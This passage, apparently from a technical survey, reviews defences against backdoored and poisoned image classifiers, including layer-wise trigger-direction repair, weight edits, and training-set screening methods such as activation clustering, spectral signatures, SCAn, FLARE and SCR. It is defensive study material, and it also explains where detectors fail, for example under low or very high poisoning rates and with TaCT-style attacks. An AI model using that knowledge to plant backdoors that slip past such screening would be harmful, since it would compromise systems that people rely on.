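Success at this depth therefore shows that the trigger is the same in every image. It does not show that the first layer contains the backdoor, because the trigger direction there would be just as consistent in a network that had never seen a poisoned image. The calculation also explains why subtraction fails there for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware. WaNet bends the image, so the change at each pixel depends on where the edges are. BPP's change depends on the colours already present, and Input-Aware generates a different pattern for each image. Averaging over many images removes most of the change in these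 attacks, so subtraction can work only after the network has converted the different changes into a common response. This had happened by the second block for WaNet and BPP, but only by the fourth for Input-Aware.

The decline at later depths instead comes from the loss of image content. If a trigger moved every image to the centre of the bird cluster, triggered ships and triggered trucks would have the same activation, and no subtraction could separate them. Ahlers and colleagues similarly explain that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a stable shift, before later layers discard the content of the image. Half of the Blended images were still recoverable after the last block, so the loss was only partial there.

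### Repairing a stream of flagged inputs

In practice a defender has no clean copies of the triggered images. The deployable version of FIRE assumes that another detector has already flagged inputs as triggered and that the system must still label each one. For example, a car must still classify a road sign that has a sticker on it. The defender needs a small clean reference set (100 images in the main tests) but does not change the model's weights.

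Before use, the method records the average clean activation at all five depths. For each flagged image it then:

1. records the label that the network gives without any repair;
2. makes a copy with altered colours and some blur;
3. starts at the first depth and updates two running averages, one for the flagged images so far and one for their blurred copies;
4. estimates the trigger direction as the mean of two differences, flagged average minus clean average and flagged average minus blurred average;
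5. subtracts this estimate and completes the computation;
6. returns the new label if it differs from the original one, and otherwise moves to the next depth.

If no depth changes the label, the original label stands.

The first estimate of the direction is poor. With one flagged image and no blurred copy, the direction would run from the clean average to that image, and subtracting it would move the image to the clean average, whatever the image showed. Later images improve the estimate. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, accuracy on triggered images, averaged over the seven attacks, rose from 21.8% for the first image in the stream to 72.8% for the tenth. In three of the traffic-sign tests, accuracy fell instead, for example from 71.20% to 61.89% for Input-Aware.

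Even at the tenth image, Blended reached only 64.00%, compared with 92.97% when the researchers had true pairs and chose the best depth. The stopping rule may account for part of this gap, because it accepts any label change. If an early subtraction turns "bird" into "frog" for a triggered ship, the method returns "frog" and never reaches the depth that would have given "ship".

On an A100 GPU, FIRE took 205 to 241 milliseconds to set up and 12 to 26 milliseconds per image. ZIP, which cleans the image itself with a diffusion model, took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image, and by the tenth image FIRE was more accurate than ZIP in all 21 cases. ShrinkPad, which only shrinks the image and pads the border, took 3 to 5 milliseconds. It was less accurate than FIRE in 19 of the 21 cases and more accurate in the other two, both against FTrojan.

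The method's main weakness is that it depends on another detector. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which some of the flagged images were clean. Average accuracy at the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% when 10% were clean, and to 68.5% when 20% were. Accuracy on WaNet fell most, from 71.4% to 59.0% in the 20% condition.

In real streams, the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger could be much lower. If 1% of inputs carry a trigger and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, only about 16% of the flagged inputs are triggered. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.24% to reach the 80% in the harsher test. The results also cover only triggered images. A clean image flagged by mistake goes through the same procedure, which returns the first label that differs from the correct one. The experiments do not measure how often this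 happens.

### Steering vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues ran similar interventions on vision transformers and, unlike Ahlers and colleagues, also added the trigger direction to clean images. They used public backdoored models with 12 blocks, trained with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At each layer, they averaged the differences in activations between clean and triggered versions of the same training images, once for the classification token and once for all tokens joined together.

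Their summary covers the 33 models in which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. For each model, it uses the layer where the effect of steering increased most from the previous layer. This is where the direction starts to matter, but steering at another layer may have a larger effect.

| Images | Models | Clean images sent to the target class by adding the direction (one token / all tokens) | Triggered images returned to their true class by subtracting it (one token / all tokens) | Attack success after removal from the weights |
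|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.3% / 96.5% | 22.8% / 70.6% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 62.1% / 87.5% | 19.7% / 39.5% | 15.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 89.0% / 99.5% | 21.6% / 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All | 33 | 67.6% / 93.7% | 21.3% / 53.8% | 6.7% |

Adding the direction to all tokens worked almost as well as the trigger itself, which had a mean success rate of 97.7%. Subtracting it was less effective, especially when it was subtracted from only one token. The other tokens still carry information about the trigger, and later layers can copy that information back into the classification token.

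The last column comes from a permanent change to the model. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each weight matrix W that writes to this stream with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Multiplying an edited matrix by rᵀ gives rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the edited matrices cannot add anything along r. Karayalçin and colleagues applied the edit to the initial embedding and to the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward layer. Mean attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. After the edit, the models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy to the trigger's damage to the image.

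This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because the edit would have left intact any second backdoor route that did not use r. The small loss of clean accuracy also suggests that these models hardly need r for ordinary images. That may not be true of other models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applies weight removal to language models, where the measured direction can overlap with the one for refusing requests.

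At a poisoning rate of 5%, the edit lowered Blended's success rate on CIFAR-100 only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Every other attack's success rate fell below 5%, so Blended accounts for most of the 15.9% average on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the overlay, a picture of Hello Kitty, looks different in each part of the image, and the model may need several features to recognise it. But the same edit removed Blended on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

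The layer-by-layer results resemble those from convolutional networks. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, where it is nearly the same as adding the trigger to the image or removing it. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, steering at those layers did not reach the attack's normal success rate.

Steering the classification token gave a different order. It had little effect in early layers, and then the effect rose steeply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for the stealthy attacks (WaNet, SSBA and BPP) than for fixed triggers. For SSBA it came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that stealthy triggers leave small traces that the model can detect in each patch separately, while a fixed pattern requires it to check particular positions. In two other transformer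 designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, steering the classification token (for Swin-S, the average of all tokens) also worked from about the middle of the network for WaNet but only in the last few layers for BadNets.

In a separate experiment with similar results, the researchers made small pixel changes designed to cause misclassification, without using the trigger, and compared the resulting change in the classification token with the trigger direction. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, for images that ended up in the target class, the mean cosine rose from 0.08 at layer 5 to 0.68 at layer 6 for WaNet, and from 0.22 to 0.80 for BPP. For BadNets it never exceeded 0.10 before layer 11, where it reached 0.29.

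All the steering and weight-removal results depend on knowing the trigger, which a defender who has only the model does not.

### When several triggers need more than one direction

An attacker can plant several triggers that all lead to the same class. Suppose one trigger shifts activations by b₁ and another by b₂. Subtracting their average, (b₁ + b₂)/2, from the activations of an image with the first trigger leaves an error of (b₁ − b₂)/2. If the two shifts are equally long and at right angles, the error is 71% as long as the original shift, and the defender can instead remove the plane that contains b₁ and b₂, or a larger subspace for more triggers. If the equally long shifts are nearly parallel, the error is close to zero and one direction is enough.

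Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, tested this approach against attacks with two to eight triggers on CIFAR-10. At the final convolutional layer, they subtracted the average clean activation from the activation of each triggered image and stacked the differences in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of the variation in that matrix. For every new input, the method removes 78% of the part of its activation that lies along the first k directions. The table shows the effect of k on a ResNet-18 with four triggers, each of which poisoned 5% of the training set:

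| Directions removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Share of variation these directions account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 94.21% | 10.70% |
| 10 | 1.92% | 94.12% | 51.42% |
| 18 | 1.15% | 94.04% | 62.15% |
| 50 | 1.15% | 92.00% | 78.09% |
| 100 | 1.15% | 57.00% | 86.53% |

One direction was clearly not enough, and ten were nearly as good as eighteen. With eighteen, mean attack success over six types of network fell from between 94.2% and 99.8% to 2.07%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.24 percentage points.

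These results do not show that four triggers need eighteen directions. Four would be enough if each trigger shifted every image by the same vector, and the table has no entry between one and ten directions. The differences are also measured from the clean average rather than between paired images, so they include image content as well as the triggers' effects. For example, a triggered image of a ship differs from the average partly because it shows a ship. Even a single trigger would therefore produce many directions, and the experiments include no single-trigger case for comparison. The collapse in clean accuracy at k = 100 confirms that the later directions represent ordinary image content.

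The defender must also have samples that carry the attacker's triggers. Chatterjee and colleagues call this "a strong, near-oracle assumption". To relax it, they computed the directions from four of their eight trigger types and tested the other four. Attack success was 2.14% for the new types, compared with 0.85% for the known ones. The shifts from different triggers may have become similar enough by the last convolutional layer that a shared subspace could cover them all. However, two of the eight types stamp the same patch on test images, so if the split separated them, one of the "new" triggers was the same as a known one at test time. The study looked at only one layer, so it doesn't show whether earlier layers would need more directions.

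### Separation, consistency and alignment

Some findings about depth seem to conflict. FIRE repaired WaNet best after the second of four blocks. A detector that flags inputs by their distance from clean members of the target class, which *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* describes, caught 0.01% of WaNet images at about the same depth (layer 5 of 10) and 98% at layer 8. The two experiments measured different things, and studies of depth have used at least three quantities:

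- **Separation** is the difference between triggered inputs and clean members of the target class.
- **Consistency** is the similarity of the trigger displacements of different images.
- **Alignment** is the cosine between the trigger displacement and the class direction.

Separation between triggered ships and clean birds is low in early layers because the network has not yet grouped images by class. Even an ordinary ship would not stand out among birds there. Separation rises in layers where the clean birds form a cluster that does not yet include the triggered ships, and it falls again if the ships enter that cluster in later layers. A detector that compares inputs with the target class should therefore use activations from the second half of the network, usually a little before the end.

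The shift can be consistent before classes have formed. Consistency starts high for fixed triggers and tends to fall as later layers combine the trigger with the image's content. For triggers that vary with the image, it starts low and rises once the network responds to all of them in the same way. WaNet's displacements were consistent before its images were separable from clean birds. Input-Aware's images were separable before their displacements were consistent. At layer 5, the distance detector already caught 61% of them, while subtraction recovered fewer than 9%.

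Alignment has no clear meaning until the class prototypes are well separated. Amula and colleagues found high alignment in later convolutional layers but measured only the last three.

High alignment also limits consistency. Suppose the prototypes for ships, trucks and birds form an equilateral triangle. A trigger that moves ships and trucks straight toward the birds then moves them in directions 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.5. A shift therefore cannot be perfectly aligned for every class and also the same for all images. A trigger can be moderately aligned and moderately consistent, for example by adding the same "bird" component to every image without removing the features of its true class. The Input-Aware results after the last block fit this description, since one subtraction returned 88.13% of the images to their various true classes.

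### Useful depth by type of attack

The right depth depends on both the task and the attack, and a defender usually knows only the task. In FIRE's CIFAR-10 tests with the smaller network, subtracting the trigger direction after the second block had the best average over the seven attacks of the five depths tested, at 72.4%, but it recovered only 8.84% of Input-Aware images. No single layer was adequate for every attack, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to examine several. The table lists the depths at which adding or subtracting the trigger direction worked. These depths are useful for removing a trigger's effect, but a detector based on separation may need a later layer.

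| Type of trigger | Attacks | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | BadNets, TrojanNN | First convolution to block 3 of 4 (BadNets only) | All tokens: from the first layers. Classification token: last few layers for BadNets |
| Fixed change to the whole image | Blended, FTrojan | First convolution, with block 1 often nearly as good | All tokens: from the first layers (Blended only) |
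| Warping | WaNet | Block 2, with block 3 slightly worse | All tokens: from a few layers in. Classification token: from about the middle |
| Fewer colour shades | BPP | Block 2, with block 3 slightly worse | Classification token: earlier than for fixed triggers |
| Invisible noise that differs for each image | SSBA | No result | Classification token: from layer 5 or 6 of 12 |
| Visible pattern that differs for each image | Input-Aware | Block 4 only | All tokens: incomplete effect in early layers |

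## Screening a training set for triggered samples

A defender who holds the suspect training set can compare the activations of samples that have the same label, without knowing the trigger. Most screening methods share these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the normal way.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activation at a chosen layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
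4. Score the samples in each group, or split the group into clusters.
5. Remove the suspicious samples.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender discards the first network, so it does no harm if that network learns the backdoor. The network must learn it, because otherwise the trigger would not shift the activations of triggered samples. The methods differ mainly in the fourth step.

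### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting each class in two, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. For each label, the defender:

1. takes the activations of the last hidden layer;
2. reduces each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another;
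3. splits the class with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each sample to the nearer one;
4. decides whether either cluster is poison.

K-means with two centres always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so a further test is needed to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. The simplest test is to compare the clusters' sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held almost exactly 15% and 85% of it, whereas clean classes split somewhere between 47/53 and 30/70. A slower test is to train another network without the suspicious cluster and use it to label that cluster. For example, if the attacker labelled stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit", the new network should classify them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues found this test the most reliable.

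The original results are now mainly of historical interest. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Clustering activations also made no errors on a small traffic-sign set or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". The networks were small, the triggers were fixed, and at least a tenth of the target class was poisoned.

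### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used a ranking instead of clusters in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each label, the defender:

1. computes the mean activation ā of all samples with that label, including any poisoned ones;
2. subtracts ā from every activation and stacks the results in a matrix;
3. finds the matrix's top right singular vector v, the direction in which the class varies most;
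4. gives each sample the score τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²;
5. removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected.

The original tests added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most tests, no more than about ten poisoned images remained after screening. The worst case was an attack that the first network had learned only partly, with a success rate of 74.20%, where 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, that attack's success rate was still only 2.00%, close to the 1.20% for a network trained without poisoned images.

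The method removes many clean images because it treats every class alike. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images removes 750 from each of the ten classes, which discards at least 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed between 92% and 93%. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) objected that the defender has to know the share of poisoned samples and the target class. They applied the same search for a top direction to gradients with respect to the input pixels, and also used the result to identify the target class.

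With both methods, a varied class might split along its natural subgroups instead of into poisoned and clean samples. The poison still separated from the clean samples when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Chen and colleagues suggest that training doesn't require a network to learn the differences within a merged class, but does require it to tell the poison's original class from the target class.

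### Why the poisoned share of a class matters

Consider one class along the direction in which the trigger moves its samples. Let the clean samples have mean 0 and variance 1 along that direction. A share ε of the class carries the trigger and lies δ further along, with the same spread. The mean of the whole class is then εδ, which is εδ away from the clean samples' mean and (1−ε)δ away from the poisoned samples' mean. The displacement therefore adds this much variance:

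(1−ε)(εδ)² + ε((1−ε)δ)² = ε(1−ε)δ²

If δ is 5 standard deviations, the added variance is 2.25 at ε = 10% but only about 0.25 at ε = 1%. Clean birds might vary most in another direction, such as distance from the camera, with a variance of 2. At 10%, the total variance in the trigger direction is 3.25, so the top singular vector points roughly along it. At 1%, the total is only 1.25, so the top vector points along the camera-distance direction instead, and birds at unusual distances get the highest scores.

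Poisoned samples are no harder to separate at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10% once the right direction is known, but finding that direction is difficult. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations along it would catch 99.4% of the poisoned samples and 0.6% of the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that their method works if the two means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoning rate and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This minimum is 7.7σ at 10% poisoning and 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at smaller distances. Attackers can keep the poisoning rate low. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested on models that process program code succeeded completely, even at 1% poisoning.

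A large share causes a different failure. The spectral score measures distance from the class mean, and when half the class is poisoned both groups are equally far from it. Beyond half, the clean samples become the outliers and the smaller cluster. Attacks that relabel images reach this point easily when classes are small. If the overall poisoning rate is p and the target class originally made up a share q of the data, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p):

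| Training set | Clean images per class | 1% poisoning rate | 5% poisoning rate | 10% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 67% | 91% | 95% |

Activation clustering can fail when poisoned images make up a large share of the target class. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned half of the target class in ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and clustering caught none of the poisoned images. In another experiment, they kept the overall poisoning rate at 10% but spread the poison over five target classes, so that about 17% of each class was poisoned. Clustering then caught 97.46% of BadNets images, 79.72% of Blended images and 99.44% of SSBA images.

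### SPECTRE and SCAn

Natural variation can hide a small share of poisoned samples. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by rescaling the activations so that clean samples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the bird example, the variance due to framing shrinks from 2 to 1, while the variance along the trigger direction stays at 1.25 and becomes the largest.

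Whitening needs the covariance of the clean samples (their spread in every direction), but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust covariance estimate, which limits the influence of a minority of outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows by construction that both whitening and the robust estimate are necessary. Without whitening, enough natural variance can make the top direction, the one with the greatest variance, almost perpendicular to the poison direction. With an ordinary covariance estimate, whitening reduces the variance along the trigger direction to 1, the same as in every other direction, so the top direction becomes random.

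Even perfect whitening leaves sampling noise. With n samples in d dimensions, a standard statistical result is that the top direction cannot reveal an increase in variance smaller than about √(d/n). For 5,050 images and 512 numbers per activation, this limit is 0.32, so an increase of 0.25 would go undetected. Detection would require a larger displacement, more images or fewer dimensions.

SPECTRE also needs a clean majority. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SCR* and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. When about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class was poisoned, it caught between 83% and 100% of the poisoned samples in seven attacks. It caught only 37.52% in a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the class. On CIFAR-100, with a 5% poisoning rate, it did no better than random selection at finding BadNets images. It caught 82.84% of them, but the target class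 held 2,500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, so picking 2,500 at random would have caught about 83%.

SCAn, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, replaces the forced split with a statistical test. It treats each activation as a sum:

a(x) = μ_c + e

Here μ_c is the typical activation of class c, and e is variation, such as lighting or pose, that SCAn assumes has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a clean set, which was 1% to 10% the size of the training set in the original tests. For each class, SCAn then tests whether the activations fit better as one group around a single centre or as two groups around different centres with the same variation. If two groups fit much better, SCAn reports the class as poisoned. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) points out that this simplification limits SCAn, because it allows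 clean and poisoned samples to differ in their mean but not in their covariance.

Knowing what normal variation looks like helps when clean and poisoned activations overlap. Tang and colleagues showed this with an attack called TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. They relabelled triggered images from that class, 2% of the data, and added "cover" images from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. With 1% cover images, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of others. The network had to combine the trigger with the source class's features, and the poisoned activations overlapped with the clean ones. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SCAn caught all the TaCT images, while spectral signatures caught 29.76% and activation clustering caught none.

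SCAn still often misses attacks that poison only a small share of the training set. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found the target class in all four CIFAR-10 attacks with a 5% poisoning rate but in only one of seven with a 1% rate. It also caught nothing in Yuan and colleagues' all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves inputs from each class to the next. They suggest that its search for an anomalous class fails when there are several target classes.

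### Combining the two classic methods on chest X-rays

In September 2026, Tamang's *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested whether the two methods from 2018 could compensate for each other. Tamang converted each spectral score to a percentile rank within its class and averaged it with the clustering flag (1 or 0). To test this, Tamang added a small white square to images from CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 tiny chest X-rays in two classes, and trained five networks at each poisoning rate.

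The table uses AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Clustering true positive rate | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
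| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

Because k-means also splits clean classes, Tamang flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The last row shows zero because, with half the class poisoned, neither cluster was small enough, so the method flagged nothing in any class. The rule can also flag clean data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method falsely flagged 1,731 images with one of the five networks, 1,499 with another, and none with the other three. Natural subgroups, such as near-duplicate photographs, may be responsible. The rule would also have flagged the smaller clusters in the 30/70 splits that Chen and colleagues saw in clean digit classes.

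Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails at 50% poisoning, but the failure follows from the scoring formula, because the clean and poisoned groups are then equally far from the class mean. The milder decline on X-rays occurs because percentile ranks give every class some high scores, including the clean class. Even if every poisoned X-ray outranked every clean one in the target class, the AUROC at a 10% poisoning rate would be only about 0.90. The study measured 0.894, so the spectral ranking within the target class was almost perfect.

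The study also tested flagging only the samples that both methods flagged, with the spectral method limited to the top 10% of each class. In the one X-ray run reported in detail, this lowered the true positive rate from 100% to 61.7%, because 235 of the 1,449 images in the target class were poisoned and the spectral method could flag only 145. Combining the methods improved on spectral scores alone, but the study doesn't show that it improved on clustering alone. It also gave no protection at 50%, where both methods failed.

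### Using many layers, or finding the best one

Activation clustering uses only the last hidden layer. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at several layers and found that no single layer separated poisoned images from clean ones in every attack. In an all-to-all version of BadNets, the poisoned images were separate from the clean ones at layers 6 and 10 but mixed with them again in deeper layers. In an all-to-all WaNet attack, they were hard to separate at most layers.

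FLARE combines activations from every convolutional layer and doesn't need any samples known to be clean. At each layer, it uses stored averages from the network's normalisation step to measure how unusual each value is, and keeps the most extreme value in each channel. It joins these values into one list per image, compresses the lists and clusters the whole training set. The deepest layers tend to split clean images by class, so FLARE drops layers from the end until most of the data stays in one cluster. It then divides the data into two clusters and flags the one that holds together over the wider range of densities. This assumes that a shared trigger makes poisoned samples unusually compact.

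Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. It caught more than 95% of the poison in every attack except an untargeted WaNet attack with random wrong labels, where it caught 80.52%. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.27%. Activation clustering caught less than 1% of the poison in every all-to-all and untargeted attack. An all-to-all attack poisons only about a tenth of each class, so clustering can't have failed there because poison made up a large share of the class. For ordinary BadNets, Hou and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.54% for clustering, while Yuan and colleagues report zero at the same poisoning rate. With half the class poisoned, the result evidently depends on how an implementation chooses between the clusters.

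Results from retraining after FLARE also show why attack success should be compared with a baseline from a network that was never poisoned. An untargeted Blended trigger still caused errors on 63.59% of images in the retrained network, but it caused errors on 69.55% in the unpoisoned one, because the overlay makes images hard to recognise.

Yuan and colleagues choose one layer automatically and replace activations with gradients. Their method, AGPD, calculates how a small change in each channel would affect the score of the sample's labelled class. A poisoned truck and a clean bird may end up at similar activations, but the directions of these gradients can still differ. AGPD works in three stages:

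1. For each class and layer, measure the angles between the samples' gradients and the gradient of one clean reference sample.
2. Pick the layer at which one class's gradients are most unusually spread out, and treat that class as the target.
3. Repeatedly remove the samples in that class whose gradients are furthest from the clean reference.

The classes differed most in the later intermediate layers, which fits the general finding that separation peaks a little before the end of the network. With ten clean samples per class, AGPD caught an average of 96.66% of the poisoned samples across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. One clean sample per class was enough to catch more than 90% in many of the attacks. When every class is a target, the method uses a fixed threshold for the spread instead.

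### Residuals from clean references

Yang and colleagues published SCR in November 2026. A class mean is a poor standard for an unusual but genuine image, so SCR builds a separate standard for each one. It finds the mixture of clean images with the same label whose activation is closest to that of the suspect image. If h is the suspect activation and the hⱼ are the clean ones, the residual is

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

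An image of a bird at middle distance might be close to a mixture of a close-up and a distant bird, leaving a small residual. An image of a truck with the trigger leaves a larger residual, but so does any bird unlike the references, so SCR tests for residuals that share a direction. In each class, it fits one group of residuals centred on zero and another centred on an unknown shift u. It selects classes whose shift is far longer than is typical of the other classes, and flags the samples whose residuals project furthest onto u. The threshold is set by scoring each clean image against a mixture of the others.

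The main tests used 30 clean images per class and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, with 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test. The table gives average true and false positive rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 39.99% / 0.00% | 65.91% / 0.00% | 65.73% / 0.00% |
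| SPECTRE (told the target class and amount of poison) | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% |
| FLARE | 41.25% / 10.25% | 52.69% / 1.08% | 33.26% / 0.25% |
| AGPD | 71.19% / 4.08% | 43.32% / 0.18% | 63.93% / 15.77% |
| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |

FLARE and AGPD did much worse here than in their own papers, where poisoning rates were mostly 10%. FLARE detected 7.00% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. Against SSBA at 5%, it detected 0.88% of the poisoned images and flagged 49.66% of the clean ones, which suggests that it picked the wrong cluster. AGPD completely missed three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

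Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of SCR to test which ones mattered. Using the plain class mean as the standard lowered the average true positive rate to 90.51% on CIFAR-10 and 44.44% on Tiny-ImageNet. Scoring by the length of the residual instead of its projection onto the shared direction lowered the rate to 70.23% and 25.48%, so direction was much more informative than distance for this method.

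The false positive rates understate the share of clean images lost from the affected classes, because SCR removes samples only from the classes it selects. The average rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 is nearly 1,000 clean images. If they all came from the target class, SCR removed about a fifth of that class's clean images, although the threshold was meant to remove only 1%. For TaCT the rate was 5.94%, which would be more than half of the class. This is probably because SCR fits the shared direction to the suspect images, which raises their scores relative to the clean references. After retraining on CIFAR-10, attack success was 0.54%, and accuracy on the target class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left attack success at 93.56%.

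### Choosing a method

SCR has the best results so far when about 30 trusted samples per class are available and only one class is a likely target. It judges normality by the trusted samples rather than by the majority of the class, so it still works when most of the class is poisoned. That many trusted samples may be hard to obtain, since 30 per class is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, equal to 6% of the size of its training set. AGPD is the better-tested choice when only one to ten trusted samples per class are available or several classes could be targets, but it has performed poorly against clean-label attacks.

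If a defender has no trusted samples, the choice of method depends on how much of one class an attacker could have supplied. SPECTRE suits a small share and FLARE a high poisoning rate, although SPECTRE's results above relied on information that a defender would have to guess. A defender who cannot bound the share can run both and inspect whatever either one flags, though inspection is less useful against clean-label attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the average of the images in each cluster. In their traffic-sign test, this revealed a stop sign with a sticker among the speed limits.

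Some attackers design backdoors that leave little separation between the activations of poisoned and clean samples for any of these methods to detect. Running the screen again on the retrained network is a partial check, because any remaining poison strong enough to plant a backdoor may also shift activations in that network.

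## Detecting poisoned data that has no trigger

The screening methods above work best when a trigger moves the activations of many samples in a similar direction. Poisoning without a trigger causes no such shift, whether it aims to lower overall accuracy or to change the answer on a few chosen inputs. The poisoned samples may still share some other feature, such as lying unusually close to the wrong class, but which feature they share depends on the attack.

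Attacks on a single input leave the least evidence. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried in each attack to make a CIFAR-10 model misclassify one chosen photograph of an aeroplane. They altered 1% of the training images imperceptibly and kept every label. The average success rate was 78.94% across 100 photographs and nine wrong labels for each. Such an attack leaves predictions for other inputs largely unchanged, so accuracy tests don't reveal it.

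### The sphere and slab filters

Two early filters use nothing but class means. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied them for problems with two classes. Let P_y be the mean of the class named on a sample's label and P_o the mean of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a sample with activation a if it lies close enough to its own class mean:

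‖a − P_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab filter measures only how far the sample lies from that mean along the line between the two classes:

|(a − P_y) · (P_y − P_o)| ≤ s_y

The defender sets the thresholds r_y and s_y, for example so that each filter removes a fixed share of the data. The slab formula does not divide by the distance between the means, so s_y limits the projection multiplied by that distance.

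In the earlier example, the ship prototype is at (4, 0) and the bird prototype is at (0, 4). With r = 3 and s = 12, a sample at (2, 2) labeled "bird" passes the sphere filter because it is 2.83 from the bird prototype, but it fails the slab filter because its slab value is |(2)(−4) + (−2)(4)| = 16. A sample at (3, 7) with the same label fails the sphere filter because it is 4.24 from the bird prototype. It passes the slab filter with a value of 0 because its offset from that prototype is perpendicular to the line between the two prototypes.

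The slab filter improves more on the sphere filter in spaces with many dimensions. If clean samples vary by about 1 unit in each of 512 directions, their typical distance from the mean is √512, or about 22.6. A sphere of that radius would include a poisoned sample that lies 22 units from the mean toward the other class and matches the mean in every other direction. No clean sample would lie nearly that far from the mean along a single direction, so the slab filter would remove the poisoned sample.

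Steinhardt and colleagues combined the two filters, trained a linear classifier on the remaining data, and searched for the most damaging poison that could pass. They first gave the defender the true class means, which a real defender would not know. On handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even when the added poison equaled 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review was represented by 89,527 word counts, most of them irrelevant to the classification, and the class means were close together, so an attacker had many ways to stay within both filters' limits.

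### Means that move with the poison

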